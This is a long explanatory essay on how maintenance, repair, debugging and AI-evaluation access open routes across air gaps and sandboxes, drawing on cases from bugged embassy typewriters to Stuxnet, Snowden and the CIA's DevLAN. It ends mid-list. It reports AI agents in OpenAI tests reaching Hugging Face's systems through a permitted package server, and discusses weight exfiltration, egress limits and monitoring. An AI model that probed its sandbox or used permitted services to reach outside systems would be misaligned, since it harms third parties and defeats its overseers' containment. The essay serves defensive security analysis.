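# Maintenance, debugging and evaluation access as ways out of isolated AI systems

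## Isolated systems and the access they still need

An isolated system is a computer or network that its owner has deliberately cut off, physically or by software, from the internet and other outside networks. Armed forces keep classified files on such systems, and stock exchanges, insurers and operators of critical infrastructure use them too. AI companies now use software-isolated systems to test models that can write and run code.

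Isolated systems rarely stay completely isolated for long. Someone has to fix software faults and failed parts, manage accounts, and test new versions. Each job gives a person, device, file or program a legitimate reason to cross the boundary, and much of what has entered or left isolated systems without permission did so during such work. AI adds a complication because the program inside the boundary may itself be able to look for a way across.

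### Air gaps and sandboxes

The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a system has no network connection to outside systems. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it by two conditions: the two systems have no physical connection, and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. The definition excludes automatic transfer but still allows data to cross, as in the glossary's example of a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

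Practitioners use "air gap" more loosely. TechTarget, a publisher of technology guides, applies it to equipment in its own environment, to equipment that shares a room or rack with other machines but not their network, and to "logical" air gaps, where machines share a network but encryption or access rules separate them. A logical air gap doesn't meet Shirey's definition, because the machines are physically connected and only software limits what passes between them.

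A sandbox is an example of this kind of software isolation. It is a restricted virtual computer, which a program simulates on a larger machine, and it is meant to contain the effects of the model's code that runs in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide presentation. They restrict which code the model can run and whether its actions affect the outside world. For some tasks, OpenAI turned off internet access but left one service open, a package server from which models could install ready-made pieces of software.

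In its July 21 notice about the same tests, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". It was isolated in the ordinary sense, since the models had no direct connection to the internet, but it was not air-gapped. The package server fetched software from public collections, so requests could pass from the sandbox to a connected machine without anyone carrying data between them. A route that runs through a permitted service instead of a direct connection is an indirect path.

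Crossing an air gap normally requires a carrier, such as a person with a drive, a delivered part or a cable that somebody plugs in. Code can leave a sandbox with nobody present if there is a fault or a wrong setting in the software that restricts it, or in a service that the rules permit. Developers accept that weakness because they can create thousands of sandboxes at once, give each a separate task and delete them all afterwards.

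People disagree about whether the stricter arrangement is still workable. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry body that deals with control systems in factories and power grids, says air gaps are very effective barriers if their owners build and maintain them correctly, but that a true air gap is no longer practical in an interconnected world. The second claim fits factories, which constantly take in new control programs and production recipes. A nuclear weapons laboratory can tolerate more inconvenience, and one now runs a commercial AI model on a classified network.

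### Model weights and agents

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, then the nineteenth-fastest supercomputer in the world, had moved to a classified network and was running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its uses there include research on how plutonium ages. Researchers from across the US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine, so it has many users even on an isolated network.

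For o3 to run on Venado, its model weights had to be there. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and setting them through training is very expensive. Running the model means putting text through a long series of calculations with those numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can do this on suitable hardware, without the developer's permission or the filters that surround the public product. Even a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

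In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Keating reported this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), a Vox article excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The guards and locks protected the weights from theft on the way but did not affect what the model might do once it was running.

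A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, runs them on a computer, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Typically, the weights sit on servers with specialised chips, the commands run in a sandbox on other machines, and only text passes between the two. An agent can therefore affect a distant computer while its weights stay where they are, and even perfect security for the weights does not limit what the agent's commands can reach.

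### What has to cross the boundary

Updates travel mostly inward. An administrator uses a connected computer to download an operating system fix, a new list of known viruses or a configuration file, copies it to removable media (USB drives, discs and other portable storage) and carries it to the isolated system. To replace o3 with a later model, Los Alamos would need another delivery of weights. Whoever carries an update in also carries whatever the supplier put into it and whatever else was on the drive. A package server removes the need for a carrier, but a request has to go out before the package can come in.

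Repair brings in people and hardware. A technician arrives with tools, often including a laptop that has been connected to other customers' machines, and a supplier sends spare parts. The broken part leaves the site, and if it is a disk, its data leaves too unless somebody wipes or destroys it first. There is usually some pressure to finish quickly. At Los Alamos, according to the passage that van der Weij excerpted, demand for the new model was overwhelming from the start and people soon came to depend on it. A system that people depend on this much cannot stay broken for weeks while managers decide who may enter the room.

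Administrators work on a system continuously, creating accounts, setting permissions, moving files and reading logs. They do this at a keyboard inside the boundary or, where the owner allows it, over a remote link from a supplier's office. Their commands enter the system, and status reports and screen contents leave it. Because administrators can change the system's rules, they can often do with permission what an outsider could do only by breaking in. Shirey defines an "inside attack" as one in which an entity with authorised access uses it in a way that the party who granted it did not approve. An entity need not be a person, so the definition covers an AI agent that uses a permitted package server for something other than installing packages, as well as a dishonest contractor.

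Debugging mainly sends data outward. The engineers who can find a fault often work for the manufacturer, far from the machine that failed, and they need logs, crash records and sometimes a copy of everything the program held in memory when it stopped. This data can include whatever the program was handling, such as passwords and cryptographic keys. The correction then comes back in as an update. Shirey's glossary mentions that moving data between systems of different security levels may require an "upgrade or downgrade", a change in the data's level of protection. This decision is awkward for debugging data because someone has to judge whether a huge file that no human can read through is safe to release.

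Testing an isolated system requires moving material in and out of it. For ordinary software, testers bring in tools and sample data and take out their findings. In an AI evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests what a model can do or tends to do. Tasks and supporting software go into the test environment, and scores and transcripts come out. Outside evaluators also need a connection to the model or a copy of it. Unlike a faulty disk drive being examined by a technician, an agent under evaluation issues its own commands throughout the test, perhaps thousands of them, and some may use the services that testers left open for the task.

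### Why developers test with reduced safeguards

Many evaluations of hacking skill are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The protections on a public AI product would distort the results. The model is trained to refuse many requests for help with attacks, and classifiers (separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs) block others. If the protected product scores badly, the developer cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the protections stopped it from using that skill.

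For that reason, OpenAI ran its 2026 hacking evaluation on models with reduced refusals and without the public product's classifiers, to estimate the most the models could do. OpenAI uses the results to work out which safeguards a model will need at release, so some of the testing has to happen before the safeguards are settled.

There is a good case for evaluating models with reduced safeguards. Users find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A developer that has tested only the protected version does not know how much depends on the protections. The drawback is that these evaluations give the model in its least restrained form tasks that require breaking into systems, and rely on the sandbox to contain what it does.

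A test of maximum capability has to run without refusals and blocking classifiers, because they change the score. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and commands and alerts staff does not change the score unless somebody stops the run. Stricter limits on outside connections do not change it either, as long as the task can be done without those connections. The need to measure full capability therefore justifies switching off refusals and blocking classifiers, but not running the test unmonitored or with more access than the task requires.

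### Three different outcomes

When this access goes wrong, harmful code may get in, data or model weights may get out, or a model may act on outside systems without its weights leaving. The defences against these problems differ considerably, though people tend to describe them all as failures of isolation.

Harmful code can enter an isolated system on a drive, in an update or inside a delivered device. Code written in advance to damage a machine can do so without contacting its author. Defending against such code means checking what enters, including suppliers and technicians as well as files.

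Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from a system. An outside thief or an employee may do it, and in principle a model could copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere. Egress controls limit where traffic leaving a system may go and how fast. Speed limits help protect weights because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights take about 23 days to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. The same limit gives much less protection to a password, which is only a few bytes long, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive.

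Limiting the volume of data is a poor way to stop a model from acting on outside systems, because a command may be only a few hundred characters long and any connection fit for downloading software can carry it. The risk depends on which machines and services the model can reach, what it may do there, and whether anyone is watching. The harm also falls on outsiders. When OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests in July 2026, Hugging Face had no part in deciding how the tests were run.

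One incident can combine these outcomes. Spies put harmful code into a network to get documents out, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers may copy their data. That is exfiltration for the company, even though the agent's developer has lost nothing. A rule against unknown USB drives would not have stopped an agent with access to a permitted package server, and a tighter sandbox would not stop a technician, so the outcomes are still worth distinguishing in each case.

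Researchers have also made infected computers leak data through sound, light, radio emissions and heat in the laboratory. Some of these methods are extremely slow. Heat carried 1 to 8 bits an hour across at most 40 centimetres (Dellinger, *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, 2026). Known attacks have relied far more on removable media, suppliers and people. The security company ESET (2021) found that all 17 families of air-gap malware then on record used USB drives.

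## Delivered equipment, visiting technicians and removable drives, 1976 to 2024

In October 1976 an IBM Selectric typewriter was shipped to the US embassy in Moscow. By the time embassy staff were using it, it contained a hidden device that detected what they typed and sent it by radio to a Soviet listening post. Typewriters of that period were highly isolated, with a power cable but no data connection. Soviet intelligence still read the output of sixteen of them, thirteen at the embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad, before the Americans found the first device in 1984.

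The later cases involve computers but have much in common with the typewriters. Something harmful came in with equipment, a data line or a drive that somebody had a legitimate reason to bring, and in most cases nobody has established exactly who brought it.

### The typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) draws on reports and interviews from the National Security Agency (NSA). The device sat inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper, and the device sensed the movement of the parts that positioned the ball. It missed spaces and hyphens because the ball doesn't move for them, so the listeners must have inferred some of the text. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour.

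That half-hour most likely came while Soviet customs held the typewriters on the way to the embassy or the consulate. Customs officers had a legitimate reason to hold incoming goods, and the altered bar looked ordinary to the naked eye. Investigators found no sign that any American had helped, but the records were unlikely to show it. The State Department destroyed its records every two years and its staff changed posts about as often, so the Federal Bureau of Investigation could not establish where the sixteen machines had stood or who had typed on them. Some later battery-powered versions of the bug had a test point for checking the batteries, but Maneki does not say who would have used it.

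The Americans had chances to find the devices earlier. They had known that a delivered object could be a bug since 1952, when the State Department discovered a microphone in a carved Great Seal that Soviet schoolchildren had given the ambassador. But they expected more microphones. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. The same year, a technician examining typewriters x-rayed only the parts connected with the power supply, assuming any modification would be there, but the bugs of that time ran on batteries. The Soviet Union forbade its own staff to use electric typewriters for classified work, and sent manual ones to its embassies only in diplomatic pouches.

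In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly country had found a sophisticated bug in its own embassy's equipment. The NSA proposed removing the electronic equipment from the US embassy in Moscow and examining it in the United States, and President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. To pass the operation off as maintenance, the ambassador told his staff that they were getting a communications upgrade, and they were pleased that it would not come out of their budget. The NSA shipped in about ten tons of equipment and took out eleven. Before shipping the replacements, it x-rayed and dismantled each item to record what it looked like inside. It then sealed the equipment in tamper-evident packaging and sent it as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect.

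The embassy needed 250 new typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, which went to the most sensitive offices. Six of the 44 typewriters that came back held bugs. A technician working alone found the first on the evening of July 23, 1984, when he noticed an extra coil on a power switch and x-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that might explain the extra circuits. The NSA then trained inspectors, who found seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow, presumably among those it had been unable to replace, and three in Leningrad. One technician recalled that many people had expected to find the bug in a cipher machine, but the bugs were in typewriters, which handled text before it was encrypted.

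Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source but does not list what was lost. The story reached American television in March 1985, and that November the State Department set up a Bureau of Diplomatic Security. In 1988 it built a facility to inspect and pack all equipment of this type before shipping it abroad.

The NSA expanded its work on tamper-evident seals and began teaching customers how to use them. Customers evidently needed the training. In the spring of 1984 an NSA chemist had visited the USS *Mount Whitney*, where the custodian of the cipher keys kept them in a tamper-proof canister. He praised the canister's plastic bags as great for storing fish bait, but he had taken all the keys out at once, which defeated the protection.

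### A consultant's line at Davis-Besse

By 2003 a supplier could introduce a problem into a customer's isolated system without delivering anything. The Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio had a plant network linked to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear. The corporate network connected to the outside through a firewall, which controls what traffic may pass between two networks. The plant therefore relied on software isolation and had no air gap. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm struck, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The firewall should have been enough protection because it blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer used.

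*Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the infection. A consultant who supplied software for one of FirstEnergy's servers had a dedicated data line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company, then spread over that line into the corporate network and on to the plant. The plant's computers slowed from the morning. At 4:50 p.m. the operators lost the display that gathers readings important to the reactor's safety, and it stayed down for almost five hours. At 5:13 p.m. they lost the plant's process computer for just over six hours.

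Neither failure affected the systems that control and protect the reactor, which had no fuel in it at the time, and the NRC did not consider the event significant. Markey (2003), a member of Congress from Massachusetts, challenged this assessment in a letter to the NRC's chairman. He asked why a plant runs a safety display if losing it has no bearing on safety, and what would have happened if the reactor had been fuelled. He also wrote that the NRC had taken seven months to alert other plants and had found no violations by FirstEnergy. The NRC was right about the harm done that day, but Markey had the better argument about the rules, since a connection that bypassed a nuclear operator's firewall had apparently broken none of them.

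Two warnings had failed to reach the plant's computer engineers, who could have acted on them. In February 2002 an NRC security order alerted plants to outside connections that bypass their protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the order and did not tell the engineers what they had done. In July 2002 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Slammer used, but the engineers did not know about it.

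The worm flooded the network and so became obvious within hours, but the line had not attracted attention. FirstEnergy responded first by requiring documentation of every external connection, which suggests that nobody had a complete list. It also put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks so that a fault in one would no longer expose the other.

Slammer picked its targets at random, so the infection at Davis-Besse was an accident. Nothing in the NRC's account suggests that the consultant knew about the infected server. The NRC said in a press release that a contractor had set up an unprotected connection.

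### Agent.btz and the search for the first drive

An air-gapped network has no outside line like the consultant's, but people still have to move files on and off it. US officers in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on thumb drives to download combat imagery and share reports after operations. In 2008 a malicious program called Agent.btz spread through the military's networks on such drives. It reached the network that the Defense and State departments use for classified material and a separate one that carries top-secret intelligence.

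Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode for *The Washington Post* from interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others. In October 2008 a young NSA analyst noticed signals coming from inside a classified network, where a program was trying to reach an outside computer for instructions. Nobody could say how long it had been there. The Finnish security company F-Secure had already found it in June, on the military computers of a NATO government. Each infected computer copied the program to any thumb drive plugged into it, and the drive could then infect other computers.

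The official account is more definite about how the breach started. Lynn (2010), then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He called the result the most significant breach of US military computers ever. A Pentagon news report from the same year, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, adds that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

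Officials who spoke to Nakashima described another likely scenario, in which a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, where the infections were most numerous, used a thumb drive in an infected computer at an internet café and then put it into a classified machine. The two versions could overlap, since a person might pick up the program in a café and pass it on during a routine transfer, but they place the event in different regions. Neither version is based on an examination of the original drive. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, and gave up on identifying the first after months of work.

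Some of the people who cleaned up after Agent.btz also doubted that spies had sent it. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, described it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category. An officer told him that Russian hackers had used the code before, "but who knows?" Lynn repeated to Shachtman that the program was tied to a foreign intelligence service but declined to discuss the evidence. Some of Nakashima's sources had no doubt that the program was aimed at the Defense Department, while others suspected Russian organised crime. Russia called the allegation groundless. The infection and its spread by drive are well established, but the first carrier and the sponsor are not.

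Accounts differ on whether any secrets got out. Lynn writes only that data could have gone to servers under foreign control. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged of Agent.btz ever reaching its controller or delivering a document. An officer told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the program had collected and whether any of it had left. The networks' isolation may have helped keep data in. Shachtman notes that the classified networks had only minimal connections to the public internet, so a program that had come in on a drive would have had trouble sending anything back.

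The clean-up was still expensive and took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and had no answer after more than a month. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide, which caused a backlash among officers in the field. It partly lifted the ban in February 2010, once other protections were in place. The episode also strengthened the case for Cyber Command, a new organisation to defend military networks, which had been under discussion before anyone found the worm.

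### Stuxnet and the companies infected first

Agent.btz may have reached the classified networks by luck, but whoever wrote Stuxnet planned for an air gap from the start. The worm was meant to sabotage machinery in Iran's uranium enrichment programme by altering its controllers (small computers that run motors, valves and the like). Engineers often program such controllers from computers with no internet connection, so the worm had to be carried to those computers and then work without further instructions.

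Every copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, so Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) could reconstruct much of its spread in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for Symantec. From 3,280 samples, they traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, which took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organisations.

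Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified five Iranian companies, mainly from the network names in the records. Four worked in industrial automation: Foolad Technic and Behpajooh in Isfahan, Neda Industrial Group, and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, though Kaspersky said it might instead have been Kala Naft, another company under sanctions.

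Kaspersky concluded that the attackers chose these companies as a way into a place with no direct internet connection. Contractors can bring staff and files into sites that outsiders cannot enter. They also keep drawings and control programs for the plants they serve, and Stuxnet collected such files, so an infected contractor was useful to the attackers even if the worm spread no further. The attackers probably chose the companies deliberately, since they infected the same computer at Foolad Technic in June 2009 and again in April 2010, and hit Behpajooh three times.

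They also lost control of the worm. It entered Behpajooh in March 2010 and spread from there to a network that Kaspersky said most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From that network it reached thousands of systems in two or three months, including some in Russia and Belarus. The security company VirusBlokAda reported the worm on June 17, 2010, about a year after the earliest sample in Symantec's timeline. By late September Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran.

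How the worm got into the first computers is less certain. Falliere and colleagues inferred that somebody at one organisation had plugged a single infected USB drive into three machines on the same day. Kaspersky concluded from the same pattern that email was an unlikely route there. It also considered a drive almost impossible for the first infection, at Foolad Technic, because the file had been created only about twelve hours earlier. That conclusion seems too strong, because Symantec warned that time zones and wrongly set clocks could distort these figures, and the worm's authors could have sent the finished file electronically to somebody in Isfahan, who would have needed only to carry a drive across town.

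The worm's known path ends at the contractors. The records list computers but do not identify who moved a drive from one to the next. Falliere and colleagues suggested that a "willing or unknowing third party", perhaps a contractor with access to the facility, had brought the worm in, but they labelled the whole scenario as speculation.

### Who carried Stuxnet into Natanz

Journalists have since offered two candidates. In 2019 Zetter and Modderkolk reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, citing intelligence sources, that the American and Israeli services had asked the Dutch service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the enrichment plant at Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He first supplied data that helped the developers write the worm. According to a summary in SC Media's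 *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he later returned and either installed the worm from a USB drive himself or infected the system of an engineer at the plant, who may have carried it further without knowing.

In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different account in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. It named an AIVD agent, Erik van Sabben, and indicated that the worm had arrived with water pumps. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack, SecurityWeek reported. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. The objection is serious if the worm was supposedly in the pump itself, but it might not apply to control equipment delivered with the pump. Michael Hayden, who headed the US Central Intelligence Agency at the time of the operation, told the newspaper he could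 not confirm the use of pumps because the information was still classified.

The newspaper also left open whether the agent understood what he was doing. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, which interviews the cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse about the report, says the agent may not have known he was planting the worm, and that it is unclear how much his superiors knew. According to Scherpenisse, nobody can say with certainty that the AIVD actively participated.

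The Dutch government has not clarified this. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, ministers declined to discuss the services' methods in public. The chamber's intelligence committee held an extra meeting with two ministers on January 18, 2024, and afterwards saw no reason to ask further questions.

The infection records do not necessarily conflict with the reports about individuals, because they concern different periods. The 2019 and 2024 accounts describe an operation that began in 2007, while the companies Kaspersky named received versions from 2009 and 2010. Someone working inside Natanz could have delivered an early version, and contractors a later one. *De Volkskrant* reported that the operation ruined about a thousand centrifuges and set the Iranian programme back several years.

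The records support the five initial targets, their dates and most of the company names fairly well. It is still disputed who the person at Natanz was, what his nationality was, whether he used a drive, and whether he acted knowingly.

### How common drives are as a route

A few famous cases might give a misleading picture of how malware usually crosses air gaps. The closest thing to a systematic check is ESET's survey of 17 malware families, all of which used USB drives. The survey, presented in *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), counted only malware that provides covert, offline communication between an air-gapped system and the attacker. Williams (2021) reported in *ESET analyses malicious frameworks targeting physically isolated networks* that the 17 were all such families known at the time. They had come to light over 15 years, four of them in 2020 alone, and according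 to SecurityWeek every one was written for Windows.

The survey's definition partly explains why all 17 cases relied on drives, since a USB drive is the most convenient object for carrying messages back and forth across an air gap. The definition excludes a worm that gets in by accident and can't send anything back to its operators across the gap. It would also exclude a bugged typewriter or an unguarded data line. But it would have admitted malware that communicated by sound or heat, so the reliance on drives also suggests that governments and criminals with a choice of methods have so far preferred the most convenient one.

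A more basic limit is that ESET could count only attacks that somebody had found. An isolated computer does not send alerts to a security company, and an operator who discovers an infection on a secret network has good reason to keep quiet about it. Malware is easier to find when it also reaches connected machines, and removable drives spread it widely, so the survey may overstate the share of attacks that used drives. It also cannot show how often attackers got in by tampering with equipment before delivery, a method that trained inspectors looking for bugs in Moscow missed for eight years.

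Removable drives also cause accidental infections, even in places where staff should be careful. *Replication Through Removable Media* (2020), an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US research organisation MITRE, describes one at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany. Operators found Conficker and Ramnit, two common malicious programs that did not need a sophisticated sponsor, on a computer with no internet connection and then on eighteen removable drives in the facility. They then checked and cleaned more than 1,000 computers. Officials suspected that somebody had brought Conficker in by mistake on a thumb drive, from home or from another computer at the plant.

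ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas said of the survey that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' poor habits. Outdated systems are a particular problem because isolation makes updating harder. Bringing in fewer updates means fewer crossings of the air gap, but it leaves old flaws open to any malware that does get across.

### Knowing and unwitting carriers

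Most of the carriers in these cases had permission to be where they were, and most were probably unwitting, meaning that they believed they were only delivering a typewriter, copying a file or servicing a machine. The Soviet technicians who altered the typewriters knew what they were doing, but they never had to enter the embassy because other people took the machines in. Only the mechanic in the 2019 account of Stuxnet is described as a knowing carrier, someone who went inside aware that he was bringing in something harmful.

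An attacker does not have to recruit unwitting carriers, and they have nothing to confess. They also behave normally at a checkpoint because they do not know they have anything to hide. But the attacker cannot control where they go. An infected contractor may visit the intended plant or a steelmaker, and from the steelmaker the worm can spread around the world and be found by security researchers. A recruited mechanic can go to the right building and report what he finds there, but he can also refuse, talk or get caught.

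The public record probably overstates the share of carriers who were unwitting. A worm that copies itself is eventually found, but a spy agency keeps it secret when it places a mechanic inside a nuclear plant. The first detailed account of the mechanic in the reported Natanz operation appeared twelve years after the operation began. Investigators also tend to assume that a carrier was unwitting when they cannot find the person. One former official told Nakashima that they were "fairly confident" that Agent.btz came from someone using a public computer improperly, but nobody ever identified that person or asked what they knew.

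Background checks don't help against unwitting carriers, who have no bad intentions to detect. Inspecting what they carry works better, because a technician who suspects nothing will hand over a drive for scanning without complaint. A list of approved drives helps against a stranger's drive, but not against an approved one that picked up malware at the previous customer's site.

After these cases, the organisations mostly tightened control over the route that had been used. The State Department inspected its shipments, FirstEnergy documented its connections and the Pentagon banned removable drives. Such measures are much weaker against someone who already has access to the files and decides to take them. The Pentagon's new defences did not stop a huge quantity of classified material from reaching WikiLeaks soon afterwards. The government charged an Army intelligence analyst over the transfer.

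## Administrators, support contractors and debugging data, 2010 to 2025

The analyst in the WikiLeaks case was Chelsea Manning, a US Army soldier then known as Bradley Manning. In 2010, while serving in Iraq, she copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from a classified network and passed them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Her work required intelligence about the war in Iraq, but her account also gave her access to State Department cables from embassies around the world. The Army found out because she confided in a stranger online, who reported her. A court-martial convicted her in 2013.

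Some excess access is hard to avoid for analysts, who can't always know in advance which documents will matter. Administrators, by contrast, can move a file, restore it from a backup or repair the server that holds it without reading it. But the permissions for this work usually also allow reading and copying, and employers have often left them that broad because restricting them slows the work down.

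### Snowden's job in Hawaii

Edward Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 to work as a systems administrator for the NSA, employed by the contractor Dell. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes a technical support job that included moving large numbers of files between internal servers for other employees. He also installed updates, and in June 2012 a group of classified servers crashed after he patched them, cutting off several NSA sites from the network. A manager complained sarcastically by email. Snowden replied to everyone, added a senior executive, and received a reprimand. He began copying documents in bulk on July 12.

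Edward Snowden's job was to move files and keep servers working, but his administrator's privileges also let him search other employees' personal network drives, including those of some people who were deciding whether to hire him for another post. He copied internal NSA pages and classified pages belonging to other intelligence agencies. Several colleagues gave him their credentials when he asked, which let him reach material that his own account could not. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned. The House Intelligence Committee estimated that he copied about 1.5 million documents in total.

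The NSA monitored its networks for abnormal traffic, but Snowden's copying triggered no alert because his job involved moving large amounts of data. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more than most people's and asked him about it. Snowden gave a plausible explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter apparently ended there.

In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. He removed them by going back after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive from the new one, although his new job did not require it. In May he told his supervisor that he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3 and reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published the first story based on his documents.

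The committee's review is hostile to Snowden, calling him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator". The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that he and other critics vehemently denied its conclusions. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his former colleagues, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. This weakens the review's claims about his motives more than its account of his access, which rests largely on the NSA's technical records.

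By 2016 the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage. The committee believed that some fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the loss or prevented it, such as disabling removable media for employees who didn't need it and imposing a two-person rule for copying data onto it. The NSA listed such improvements, but many were unfinished in July 2014, more than a year after the first stories. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Narrowing access is slow because each of those people presumably has some task that would be harder without it.

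### The CIA's development network

In the spring of 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures, a CIA employee stole a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools. The agency learned of the theft only on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history and estimates that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes were taken. There were too few records to narrow that range.

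The tools came from DevLAN, a network where the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed software. The published parts of the task force's report do not identify the thief or the thief's job. Threatpost's *Theft of CIA's Vault 7 Secrets Tied to Woefully Lax Security* identified the man on trial for the theft as Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee. He had been a software developer at the centre, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

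DevLAN gave its users much more access than developers need to write and test their own tools. Users shared administrator passwords, could reach most of the cyber weapons regardless of which ones they worked on, and could go back through old data indefinitely. There was no effective control on removable media. With this much access, there must have been little practical difference between a developer and an administrator.

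Nobody noticed the theft because the agency did not monitor what users did on DevLAN and kept poor audit records of the network's servers. The agency did monitor users on its main office network. Its regular reviews of privileged users also concentrated on that network, and left out privileged users of specialised systems such as DevLAN and developers with unusual access. The task force blamed a habit of letting operational units run their own computer systems for the sake of speed. It also admitted that the agency had moved too slowly on safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches elsewhere in the government.

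The agency had certified DevLAN, and the network met every requirement in force at the time. The NRC had similarly found no violations at Davis-Besse. The task force thought the agency might still have been unaware of the loss if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state, which would have had no reason to publish them.

The task force was moderately confident that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the tools, partly because the folder was better protected and partly because, at several terabytes, it was harder to export. This modestly supports the idea that the size of model weights helps protect them, although the task force called its conclusions about the extent of the loss "educated assumptions".

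The task force recommended separating tools, people and networks from one another and strictly limiting who could reach the tools. The public learned of this in 2020, after a redacted excerpt became evidence in court. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, obtained the excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. He used it to ask the director of national intelligence what the agencies had done since.

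### Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

Better monitoring would have helped the CIA, but monitoring works only if people report what they see. At Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts, colleagues several times caught a junior computer specialist reading intelligence while he was leaking it.

Jack Teixeira maintained classified systems for an intelligence squadron at the base, including the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communication System, a top-secret network from which Snowden had also copied documents. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) states that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence on it. Teixeira's account gave him access to both. Investigators believe that he began posting classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, as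 early as February 2022. At first he rewrote passages in his own words, and from about January 2023 he posted photographs of documents.

Rules already barred him from reading whatever he liked. Under the "need to know" principle, a person must have a clearance and also require the particular information for official work. A 1995 executive order leaves the judgement of need to whoever holds the information and is deciding whether to share it. A custodian can make that judgement before handing over a paper file, but on a shared network the reader can open a document without anyone making it. The inspector general considered the approach insufficient now that so much classified material is digital. Many people in the unit thought that having a clearance and an account allowed them to read anything they could find.

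The unit had also encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. The inspector general called this improper because the briefings went well beyond what maintenance staff needed. The invitations also made it awkward to challenge a specialist for reading intelligence.

Colleagues recorded or reported four incidents to Teixeira's supervisor:

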